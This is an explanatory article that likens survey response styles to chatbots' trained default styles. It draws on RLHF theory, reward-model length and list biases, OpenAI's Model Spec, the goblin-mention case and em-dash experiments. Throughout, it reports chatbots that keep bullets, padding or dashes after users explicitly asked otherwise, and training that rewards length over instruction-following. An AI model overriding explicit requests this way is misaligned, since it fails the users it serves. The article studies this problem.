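# Trained response styles that override what the user asked for

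## Response styles in surveys and default styles in chatbots

A chatbot such as ChatGPT replies in a style that the user mostly did not choose, including a usual length, headings or bullet points, habits of punctuation, and some amount of caution. These habits come from training, and they sometimes persist after a user has plainly asked for something else. Suppose a tenant asks how to dispute a deduction from a deposit and adds, "Two paragraphs of plain prose, please, no bullet points." The chatbot replies with one sentence of prose, six bullet points that each begin with a few words in bold, and a line recommending legal advice. The advice may be correct, but the reply is not in the format the tenant asked for.

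Survey researchers have worked on a related problem since the 1940s. Some people agree with almost any statement on a questionnaire, or choose the end or the middle of every scale, regardless of the question. Researchers had to learn to distinguish these habits from opinions, and much of what they learned also applies to chatbots.

### Habits of answering a questionnaire

*Response Styles in Survey Research*, a literature review by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, defines a *response style* as a respondent's tendency to answer survey questions in a certain way regardless of content. It lists eight kinds, though most research has dealt with four: agreeing, disagreeing, choosing the extremes and choosing the midpoint.

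The acquiescent style is a tendency to agree. Take the item "My town council spends money wisely." A resident who agrees may think well of the council, or may just agree with statements. A reverse-worded item helps to tell these apart: "My town council wastes money." Someone who agrees with both has revealed very little about the council. (Someone who disagrees with both shows the opposite habit, which researchers call disacquiescence.)

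The extreme style shows up on scales with several steps. A respondent with this style who is asked to rate "The buses in my town run on time" from 1 to 7 picks 1 or 7, and does the same for the library, the parks and the price of bread. A respondent with the midpoint style gives a 4 to "Fuel taxes should rise" and to everything else. Reverse wording helps less here, because a person with a strong view of the buses would answer 7 to the item and 1 to its reverse, and so would a person who merely prefers the ends of scales. To see the difference, a researcher has to look across many items on unrelated subjects, where anyone's real opinions are unlikely to be all strong or all neutral.

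These habits can make unrelated scales correlate. If some people agree more readily than others, those people will score higher on any scale made of statements to agree with, whatever its subject. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite work by Baumgartner and Steenkamp, who found a correlation of 0.19 between consumers' concern for quality and their ethnocentrism that fell to 0.00 once they controlled for response styles. The correlation between health consciousness and environmental consciousness, which one might expect to be real, fell from 0.33 to 0.15.

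The idea is older than the term. In 1946, the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach wrote about *response sets* in tests. The encyclopedia article *Response Sets* reports that he defined a response set as a habit or temporary disposition that leads a person to answer differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. For example, on a true-false test with many true statements, a student who marks "true" whenever in doubt gains marks over an equally knowledgeable student who marks "false". The student couldn't apply this habit to multiple-choice questions on the same content.

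Cronbach's definition covers both a passing state and a lasting trait. Test instructions may create a momentary set by putting everyone in the room in a hurry for an hour. A *style* in the stricter sense belongs to the person. Another paper titled *Response Sets* (Messick, 1964) describes it as relatively enduring and visible to some degree in other tests and outside testing. There is decent evidence that such styles exist. In the studies that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas review, all four of the main styles were stable over a year, and acquiescence was stable over four years in the same respondents. Researchers have had more trouble linking the styles to personality, partly because they usually measure personality with rating scales, which the styles may distort.

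Response styles depend on more than the person answering. Telephone interviews produce more agreement and more extreme answers than paper or web questionnaires do. According to Messick's research report *Psychology and Methodology of Response Styles*, the less a respondent is able to answer from the content, the more response sets influence the answer. This observation fits chatbots rather well.

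### How a chatbot comes to have a default

The chatbot counterpart to a response style is its *default style*, meaning the length, layout, punctuation, tone and caution of its replies when nobody has specified them. Several stages of training produce this default. In *pretraining*, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The resulting network can continue a recipe, a court ruling or a forum argument in the appropriate style. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour, such as questions paired with good answers, and the network begins to answer like an assistant. Then people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer uses these judgements to train a second network, the *reward model*, which scores replies. In the usual method, the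 scores are fitted so that the probability of people preferring reply A to reply B equals 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the replies' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. A single score covers both what a reply says and how it looks, so if the reward model overrates long or bulleted replies, the chatbot will learn to produce more of them.

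Developers also change a model's default style between versions. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI describes an update of 16 March 2026 to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that reduced teaser phrases such as "If you want…". An update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 was meant to reduce overly long or bullet-heavy replies. Any measurement of that model's usual reply length made before the May update would need to be repeated.

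### The analogy, and where it breaks

| In a survey | In a test of a chatbot |
| --- | --- |
| Respondent | Model |
| Item | Prompt |
| Rating | Measured feature of the reply, such as its word count |
| Response style | Default style |

Just as a survey rating reflects both an opinion and a habit of answering, the length of a chatbot's reply reflects both what the question needs and what the model usually does. Bullets in a list of ingredients are no evidence of a default, because almost anyone would write ingredients as a list, but bullets in a letter of condolence are better evidence. As with questionnaires, it takes a range of unrelated prompts to separate the habit from the content. The distinction between a momentary response set and a lasting response style also applies to chatbots. If a user pastes in notes that already have bullets, the reply may follow their layout, which would be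 a set. Bullets that appear in new conversations on unrelated subjects reflect the model's style.

The analogy fails in three ways, each of which affects what a tester can do. First, survey researchers normally accept that people tend to agree too much and correct for it afterwards, rather than asking them to stop. Their work therefore describes many ways to detect a style but says much less about what happens when someone asks a respondent to drop it, which is the central question with chatbots.

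Repeating a question is also far easier with a model than with a person. A person who hears the same question fifty times remembers the earlier answers and probably gets annoyed. A model can answer the same prompt in fifty separate conversations with no memory of the others, provided the tester has switched off any memory feature. The tester can then add one instruction, such as "no bullet points", keep everything else fixed, and see what changes, which is a cleaner experiment than survey researchers can usually run. All fifty replies come from a single respondent, though, so they give a precise picture of that model but not of chatbots in general.

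The last difference between surveys and chatbots is the purpose of the measurement. Survey researchers want to know respondents' opinions, so a statistical correction that removes the effect of response style solves their problem. With a chatbot, the persisting style is itself the problem, and removing the effect of bullet points from a data set doesn't help a user who still gets them in answers.

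### Override and persistence share

An *explicit style request* is an instruction in which the user names a feature of the reply's form and says how it should be, such as "no bullet points" or "under 100 words". An *override*, such as the tenant's six bullets, is a reply that keeps the default for a feature the user explicitly asked to change, although the change was allowed and feasible.

A yes-or-no verdict suits bullets well enough. Length comes in degrees, and for that it is more useful to ask how much of the default is left. The *persistence share* is the part of the gap between the default and the requested value that remains after the request:

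persistence share = (observed − requested) / (default − requested)

Suppose a model's answers to a set of questions average 400 words by default and 180 words when the same questions come with a request for 100. The share of the default that persists is (180 − 100) / (400 − 100) = 80/300, or about 0.27, so the request closed nearly three quarters of the gap. The share is 0 if the model does as the user asked and 1 if the request has no effect. It can also fall outside that range. An average of 70 words would give −0.1, an overshoot, and an average of 430 would give 1.1, a move in the wrong direction. For bullets, one can use the proportion of replies that contain any. If 80% do by default and 20% still do after a request for none, the share is 0.25.

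The share can be misleading when the request is close to the default. With a default of 110 words, a request for 100 and a result of 108, it is 0.8, although the reply is only eight words too long. If the request equals the default, the share is undefined. It also depends on the scale. Logarithms treat a doubling from 100 to 200 words like a doubling from 200 to 400, and they give 0.42 for the earlier example, where plain word counts give 0.27. Neither scale is the single correct one. A reader concerned about reading time may prefer the plain count, while one who notices that the reply is still 1.8 times as long as requested may prefer the logarithm. The tester should choose a scale before seeing the results. If the request sets a ceiling such as "under 100 words", a 60-word reply satisfies it as fully as a 99-word one, so it makes sense to count anything below the ceiling as zero.

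If a user asks for 100 words and a model that usually writes 400 returns 180, that single reply is weak evidence of a pull towards the default, because the model may have miscounted. Over many replies, miscounting alone should produce lengths on both sides of 100, whereas a pull towards the default should move the average towards 400. A higher average could also mean that the model writes too much whatever the target. Requests for more than 400 words help distinguish these two explanations, because a pull towards the default should make those replies too short.

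### What OpenAI wants its defaults to yield to

The definition of override requires that the change was allowed, so it matters who sets the rules. OpenAI sets out its rules in the *Model Spec* (2025), whose 27 October version ranks instructions at five levels of authority. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can lift them in a conversation. System rules also come from OpenAI, which may vary them by product or by the user's age. The instructions of developers, meaning the companies and programmers who build on OpenAI's models, rank third, followed by those of users and then by guidelines. An instruction at a higher level takes precedence over one at a lower level, and between two at the same level, the later one does.

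Some of the Spec's own defaults have user-level authority, and users can override them only with an explicit instruction, whereas a hint is enough to override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate suspends the guideline against swearing.

Most of the rules about form are guidelines. One has the model write in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists, "unless otherwise specified". Another allows bold, italics and bullets only where they help the user scan the reply. Under the guideline on length, thoroughness and the value of a finished product, such as a complete email instead of a sketch, are reasons for longer replies. These are weighed against hard limits on output and the users' time and developers' money that redundant text takes up. The same guideline discourages excessive hedging, stock disclaimers and repeated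 apologies. The tenant's request for prose therefore ranks one level above the guideline that produces Markdown, and the bullets go against OpenAI's stated intentions as well as the tenant's.

OpenAI writes down such defaults, even though anyone may change them, to make its models' behavior predictable. A bare request for code could reasonably be answered with runnable code alone or with code and a long explanation, and a model that decided afresh each time would be hard to rely on. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls defaults "overridable starting points" and names tone, depth and format among the things users can steer.

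OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. It announced the largest revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that much of the detailed style guidance is gone, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises the changelog as saying that style should now depend more on what users prefer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the chain of command, which ranks instructions, is fundamentally unchanged and that guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override. Mowshowitz also objected to the label "style guidance" for some of what OpenAI deleted, including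 a section on loving humanity, which seems a fair complaint. If anything, the revision strengthens the user's claim to have requests about bullets and word counts followed.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not always follow its Model Spec. One reason it gives is that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, which it treats as a serious bug. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) estimated how often OpenAI's models comply. They ran the models through 596 short conversations covering the text-only parts of the Spec and had another model grade the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test covers topics ranging from honesty to dangerous requests, so none of these figures measures how often a trained style overrides what the user asked for. Guo and Wolfe also caution against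 reading much into the absolute levels, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how people use the models.

### Cases that test the definition

If a user asks which fridge to buy and gets a bulleted comparison, the bullets are only a default, even if the user dislikes lists. The case is harder when the user gives a hint. Someone who writes three long, chatty paragraphs has given some evidence of wanting prose, and under the Spec a guideline should yield to such evidence. A bulleted reply would then arguably fall short of what OpenAI wants, but it would not be an override, because the user did not ask for prose. Two testers could disagree about whether the same message contained a hint, so a count of overrides should not depend on hints.

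Requests that don't specify a feature raise a similar difficulty. "Make this easier to read" states a goal, and bullets do make text easier to read for some readers. "Keep it short" specifies a feature, length, but not an amount. A tester can check whether the reply is shorter than the default, but can't calculate a persistence share without a number for the requested length.

A model is sometimes right to disregard what the user asked for. In one of the test conversations that Guo and Wolfe describe, a developer has set up "HaikuBot", which must answer with a single haiku and nothing else. A user then asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. The model should still reply with one, because a developer's instruction outranks a user's. People who talk to a company's help-desk bot usually cannot read the developer's instructions, so when they ask for prose and get bullets, they cannot tell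 whether the bullets come from the model's default style or the company's instructions. Testers can remove most of this doubt by writing the developer's message themselves or leaving it empty.

Sometimes a model cannot meet a request. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who wants every variable renamed in a file too long for the model's output limit. The Spec's preferred reply explains the limit, does the first part and offers to continue. If the user had asked for the whole file in one message without commentary, that reply would not follow the request, but it would not be an override either. It is often less clear whether a model can meet a request, and repeated sampling helps to find out. If the model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, it clearly can meet the request, and inability poorly explains the other 70. If it never succeeds, the cause could be inability or a very strong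 default, and the tester has to try something else, such as rewording the request or supplying an example of the wanted form.

Caution is the most awkward case, because a caveat can be a habit or a piece of information. If a user describes a mushroom that could be either an edible species or a poisonous one and asks, "Is it edible? Yes or no, no caveats," the model has good reason not to choose, because a bare "yes" could kill someone. If the user asks whether water boils at 100 °C at sea level and the model recommends consulting a professional, the caution is purely a default. A workable test is whether the user would believe or do anything different if the cautious sentence were removed. Removing it would matter for the mushroom question but not for the water question. Many questions fall between these two, and careful people disagree about how much doubt the facts warrant. For those questions,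 a tester needs an independent measure of how often the model's answers are right.

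## How training produces a default style and spreads it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can turn a slight preference among the people who compare replies into a strong tendency in the chatbot.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Researchers call the chatbot in training a *policy*, meaning a rule that gives every possible reply to a prompt a probability. A policy that pursued reward alone could drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, which is normally the chatbot as it stood before this stage of training. The training then maximises

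average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over the replies the policy writes, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

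*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective. Fix a prompt, treat the probabilities of the replies as unknowns and require them to sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each reply to zero makes log(policy probability) equal to log(reference probability) + reward/β + a constant, or

policy probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

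Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the reference model answers a question with a list half the time and prose half the time. The two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores the list 0.1 higher. If β is 0.05, this bonus multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0.1/0.05) = e², or about 7.4, and the trained chatbot writes a list 88% of the time.

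Now suppose a user asks for prose, and complying adds 0.05 to the reward. The list's reward is still 0.05 higher, which multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7, so the chatbot writes a list 73% of the time. The persistence share is 0.73/0.88, or 0.83, so the request makes lists about a sixth less frequent. Complying would have to add 0.1 to bring lists down to half of all replies, and about 0.25 to bring them down to 5%.

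The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Lists with no request | Lists after a request for prose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 62% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 73% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 92% |

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid. When β, the weight on staying close to the reference model, is small enough, any advantage in validity outweighs that closeness, and the policy tends to concentrate on a few outputs.

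Under the usual formula for fitting reward models, a bonus of 0.1 corresponds to raters choosing the list in 52.5% of comparisons. So a near-even split among raters turns into lists in 88% of replies. The chatbot would reproduce the raters' split only if β were 1.

The example simplifies in ways that mostly make the request look weaker than it would be. It assumes that the request has no effect on the reference model's output, but a reference model that has already had some fine-tuning would write prose more often when asked. If it did so 95% of the time, the same rewards would produce lists in only about 12% of replies. Real training also stops short of the optimum that the formula describes. The 0.05 reward for complying is invented, and because a reward model scores a reply together with its prompt, it could in principle learn to penalise lists heavily whenever the user has ruled them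 out. Whether a style bonus outweighs a request therefore depends on both the bonus and the reward for complying, and researchers have measured the bonus much more than the reward for complying.

### What reward models favour

Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that reward models usually favour longer replies. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on human comparisons, then trained a small second network to predict its scores from length alone. Scores rose steeply with length among short replies and levelled off among longer ones, in some cases dipping slightly at the end. People had preferred the longer reply in 58% of the test pairs, so a reward model could do better than chance just by favouring length. This pattern works against users who ask for short replies, because each extra word raises the score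 most when a reply is short.

Because length tends to occur with other features, such as detail and effort, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of replies that differ mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite a reply to exaggerate the feature, for example by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. Then they had it rewrite the result without the feature, so that both replies in the pair showed the effects of rewriting. They did this for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people, four open reward models trained on the same preference data, and three commercial chatbots judged every pair.

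The models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with the majority in more than 50% of cases for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, because people chose the lists about as often as the reward models did.

When a reward model favours jargon that people don't prefer, the fault is in the reward model, which has learned something false about its raters. A preference for lists, on this evidence, reflects what raters like, so a more accurate model would favour lists too. The fault there lies in later training, which turns a majority taste into a habit and applies it even to a user who has asked for something else.

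Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the bonuses in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two replies had list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. A 65.5% preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.64 in reward, more than six times the bonus in the example above, but the lists probably weren't responsible for all of it, since a writer who structures a reply carefully may also take more care over its content. On the artificial pairs, where content should be nearly constant, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

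These figures come from short English questions with three judgements per pair, so the human majority is fairly noisy. The questions for the tests of lists, length and jargon came from a public site for comparing chatbots, and Bharadwaj and colleagues kept only single sentences ending in a question mark. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much of the bonus for a list remains when the user has objected to lists.

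### Longer replies without human raters

Long replies can have causes other than raters' tastes. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained three small open chatbots to write how-to instructions. Each prompt gave a goal, the available resources and the number of steps. A judge model compared the chatbot's procedure with one from a web page and gave a reward if it found no failure that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. People had helped check the judge's accuracy, but nobody rated replies during training.

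In the main runs, the chatbot also earned a reward for staying close to the length of the web page's procedure. Preliminary runs with two of the three chatbots did not include this reward. The table gives lengths in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

| Chatbot | Length reward | Average tokens | Length relative to the original | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
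| Qwen3 4B | Yes | 98 | 1.01 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | No | 130 | 1.34 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 97 | 1.00 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 149 | 1.53 | 67.0 |

The prompts in all these runs asked for one concise sentence per step and the same level of detail as in the examples supplied. Even so, without the length reward, the two chatbots wrote procedures a third to a half longer than the originals. Of the experiments discussed here, this one is most like the list example, because the chatbots gained more reward from extra words than from following the instruction.

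Chang and colleagues found in early experiments that padding a procedure could raise the judge's score even when they tried to add no new information. In the outputs of seven chatbots, a procedure that was longer by 10% of the original's length had about 16% higher odds of passing, after they accounted for topic, number of steps and resources. They attribute the high scores of the longer runs to a bias toward length. Some of the gain may be real, though, because a missing time or temperature counted as a failure and extra words can supply those details. The experiment also doesn't entirely rule out the influence of human taste, because the judge learned from the verdicts of GPT-5, a chatbot whose own training probably included human preferences.

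Replies can also grow longer in training that is further removed from raters. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics directly after pretraining, without any human-written solutions. They rewarded replies for a correct answer and the required structure, not for length, but the replies still grew longer. To check whether harder problems were the reason, they tracked easy questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt, and those replies grew too. They call this *length inertia*. When they doubled the maximum length from about 16,000 tokens to 32,000, the average reply became nearly twice as long, with little improvement in reward.

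They attribute the growth in reply length to how the algorithm added up a learning signal over all the tokens in a reply without dividing by the number of tokens. A correct reply of 2,000 tokens therefore changed the model roughly four times as much as one of 500. A long wrong reply also counted for more, but in the opposite direction, so the undivided sum alone doesn't determine whether replies get longer or shorter. The comparison of training runs is more convincing, because replies grew with the undivided sum but stayed about the same length when Tang and colleagues divided by length.

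The algorithm scores each reply relative to the model's other replies to the same question, so a question that the model gets right every time provides almost no learning signal. The extra length on easy questions therefore probably spread from harder ones. All this concerns the working that a model writes before giving a mathematical answer, much of which a chatbot's user might never read, so we shouldn't assume that ordinary replies would lengthen by the same amounts. But it does mean that a developer can accidentally produce a default length that no one preferred.

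### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a well-documented case of a habit spreading, in which the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. The company found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this caused little alarm.

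Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in replies from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy came with a standing instruction to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. It accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per reply nearly 80 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

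A playful instruction could explain some of this by itself. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the advantage, but a small one can be enough when β is small.

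The remaining third of the goblin mentions appeared in replies without the Nerdy personality, where this reward had never applied. The policy formula doesn't predict these mentions because it treats each prompt separately, so a reward under one prompt shouldn't change replies to others. But a real model uses the same network for all prompts, and a change that makes a word more likely after one instruction can make it more likely after others. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instruction.

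Reusing a model's outputs for training can then reinforce the habit. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded replies happen to mention goblins, and the model starts mentioning them more often. Developers then use some of its outputs as fine-tuning examples, and a model trained on them becomes more likely to mention goblins, even without a reward. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

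The policy formula gives an idea of how quickly such a loop could work. If a habit appears in 1% of replies and earns a bonus of 0.1, again with β at 0.05, one round of training raises it to 7%. If the developer then uses the resulting model as the reference for another round, the habit reaches 36%, and a third round takes it to 80%. Three rounds have the same effect as one round with β a third as large, because the penalty restrains movement only from the latest reference, not from the original. This calculation exaggerates what happens when a developer reuses a small part of a model's output. But in the first stage of *Ring-Zero*, Tang and colleagues did move the reference, replacing it with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

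OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures such as goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to the standing instructions for Codex, asking the model in writing to drop a trained habit, just as a user would. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported the full list of forbidden creatures, which included pigeons.

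This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't include the cleanest test, a training run that removed only the Nerdy reward. Still, the evidence is consistent. The reward favoured the words, the words rose together under both conditions, and they appeared in the data for a later model that had never had the personality. It is harder to say how common such cases are. People noticed "goblin" because it is rare and funny, but an extra qualifying clause in every third reply could spread in the same way without anyone searching for it.

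### What pretraining contributes

Reward multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a reply with a probability of zero stays at zero however much reward it would earn. A habit must therefore already exist before later training can strengthen it. On one account, pretraining supplies most of these habits, and later training only strengthens or weakens them.

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, develops this account for Markdown and the em dash. Much of the well-organised text on the internet comes from places where people write in Markdown, such as the code-sharing site GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. A network that learns to predict such text learns to use headings and bullets. It also learns, on this view, that dashes of various kinds mark the boundaries between units, since Markdown uses hyphens for list items and dividing lines. The em dash isn't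 part of Markdown, but it can mark a boundary in ordinary prose, and Freeburg regards it as what is left of the formatting when a model has to write paragraphs. Later training then sets the level. That would explain why models with broadly similar pretraining differ so much: with no instruction about form, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and Meta's Llama models used none. (How these rates respond to a request is a separate experiment.)

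Studying pretraining alone requires a *base model*, a network that has only been pretrained. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release theirs, but Meta does. Freeburg had the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B write essays of about 1,000 words on ten topics.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Words | Em dashes | Headings, bullets, bold text and numbered lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 8,186 | 4 | 28 |
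| Tuned | 9,241 | 0 | 5 |

The formatting was present before training on human preferences could have rewarded it, which supports the pretraining account. Tuning then reduced it, which is evidence against the view that preference training always adds structure and fits the idea that developers can increase or reduce formatting through training.

The four em dashes are very weak evidence. If both versions used em dashes at the same rate, all four would appear in the base model's essays about 5% of the time by chance, and more often if em dashes tend to cluster. The drop in formatting is clearer, though its size is uncertain. In the study's larger comparison, the same tuned model produced 1.9 formatting features per 1,000 words, against 0.5 in this run and 3.4 for the base model. Also, a base model given a request for an essay continues the text as a page more than it obeys the request, and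 web pages often have headings.

*Ring-Zero* adds some support from a different kind of training. Its largest model, with a trillion parameters, began to divide its working under headings such as "Step 1", though it was given no human-written solutions to learn this from and the reward didn't require such headings. The prompt did ask it to reason step by step, which is a fairly strong cue for them. A model about a tenth of the size needed an extra reward before it structured its working this way, so a style that pretraining supplies may not appear until later training brings it out.

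Freeburg also discusses a proposal by the software engineer Sean Goedecke that models' em dashes come from digitised nineteenth-century books, which used them heavily. Raters may also simply find dashes educated. These explanations are compatible with one another. A more serious difficulty, which Freeburg acknowledges, is that the Markdown account fits almost any result, because it can attribute frequent dashes to tuning that amplified the tendency and absent dashes to tuning that suppressed it. One test would be a model family with very little Markdown in its pretraining, whose base model should use few em dashes. Another would be the base version of a model whose tuned version uses many. If GPT-4.1 had begun with as few dashes as Llama, tuning would have raised the rate about twentyfold, and pretraining would explain little more than why the mark was available.

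## Formatting, punctuation and length after an explicit request

The em dash rates in Freeburg's study come from essays written without any instruction about form. Freeburg also had the models write the essays with such an instruction, so the study directly measures how much of a default remains after a request.

### Markdown and the em dash

The experiment covered twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and DeepSeek. Each wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics (three for Gemini 2.5 Pro), first with no instruction about form and then with a request for flowing prose with no Markdown, headers, bullet points, bold text or lists. Freeburg put the request in the same message as the essay topic and counted em dashes and formatting features in about 240,000 words of output.

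Markdown almost disappeared. Five of the models had used more than five formatting features per 1,000 words by default, and four of these dropped to zero. The fifth, Claude Haiku 3.5, fell from 5.4 to 0.9, a persistence share of 17%. The other seven models also ended at zero, though two had used no Markdown by default. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports a similar result from a small check. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, used a format in at least 18 of 20 replies when the prompt requested it and in at most 5 of 20 when it didn't.

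This evidence suggests that the tenant's experience of asking for prose and getting six bullets was unusual. But essays are an easy test because people normally write them in prose anyway. Advice that falls naturally into steps would be a harder test.

The same instruction reduced em dashes much more in some models than in others. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 9.09 to 0.19 per 1,000 words, while GPT-4.1's fell only from 10.62 to 9.10. The remaining dashes were not overrides, because the request didn't mention dashes. Freeburg argues that they survive because they are ordinary punctuation, which a ban on formatting doesn't cover. Some models evidently applied the request more broadly, since Claude Haiku 3.5 dropped nearly all its dashes but kept a little of its Markdown.

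Freeburg tested for an override by rerunning four of the models and adding a third condition with the sentence "Do not use em dashes." Because the requested rate is zero, the persistence share is the rate after the ban divided by the default rate.

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, no request | Markdown banned | Markdown and em dashes banned | Persistence share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
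| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0% |

A user who wanted no dashes would probably not consider a share of 34% a success. At 3.86 dashes per 1,000 words, a typical GPT-4.1 essay still contains about four. If dashes fell independently, only about 2% of GPT-4.1's essays and 21% of DeepSeek V3's would contain none. Dashes probably cluster, which would leave more essays without any. Freeburg counted em dashes in eight published essays by people and found an average of 3.23 per 1,000 words, with writers ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1 therefore used slightly more dashes under a ban than these writers averaged without one.

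The samples are small, and comparing the two runs under the same Markdown ban gives a rough idea of the error. GPT-4.1 kept 86% of its dashes in the first run and 71% in the second, while DeepSeek V3 kept 78% and then 55%. The shares of 34% and 18% could easily be off by similar amounts.

The zero for Claude Opus 4.6 is also stronger evidence than the zero for GPT-5.4. If each condition produced about 10,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 would have used about 85 dashes at its default rate and GPT-5.4 only seven or eight. A model that still used three dashes per 10,000 words would show none about 5% of the time. Three dashes would be a persistence share of 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 but 40% for GPT-5.4, so the data show that the request worked on Claude Opus 4.6 but leave much more doubt about GPT-5.4.

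Freeburg then asked for 5,000-word essays on three topics. GPT-4.1 used 14.03 dashes per 1,000 words by default and 6.97 under the explicit ban, 50% of its default rate, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 12.91 to zero. Freeburg attributes the rise to longer texts needing more transitions, where dashes tend to appear. But longer texts also contain more words, so more transitions alone wouldn't raise the rate per 1,000. With only three topics, the rise could be partly chance.

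### The November 2025 change to ChatGPT

By 2025 many people saw the em dash as a sign of machine-written text, and ChatGPT users complained that it kept using dashes after they told it to stop. OpenAI was partly responsible for the habit. Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted how often ChatGPT used the dash in response to users' preferences.

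In November 2025, just after the release of GPT-5.1, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT now followed custom instructions not to use em dashes, which he called a "small-but-happy win". Custom instructions are saved in the settings and apply to every conversation. The default did not change, so users who had given no such instruction would still see dashes. Some users reported that the ban worked less reliably when they typed it into the chat instead. These reports are anecdotal, and some of the difference may arise because an early request can lose its effect in a long conversation.

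Freeburg's experiment began about three months later and put the ban in the chat message itself. GPT-5.4 complied, which suggests that custom instructions were no longer necessary, at least for a single essay. But GPT-5.4 also used few dashes by default. OpenAI may have made the model better at following the request, or it may have weakened the habit so much that there were few dashes left to suppress. Freeburg didn't test GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, so the experiment can't show whether compliance improved in November 2025.

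### Benchmarks of format requests

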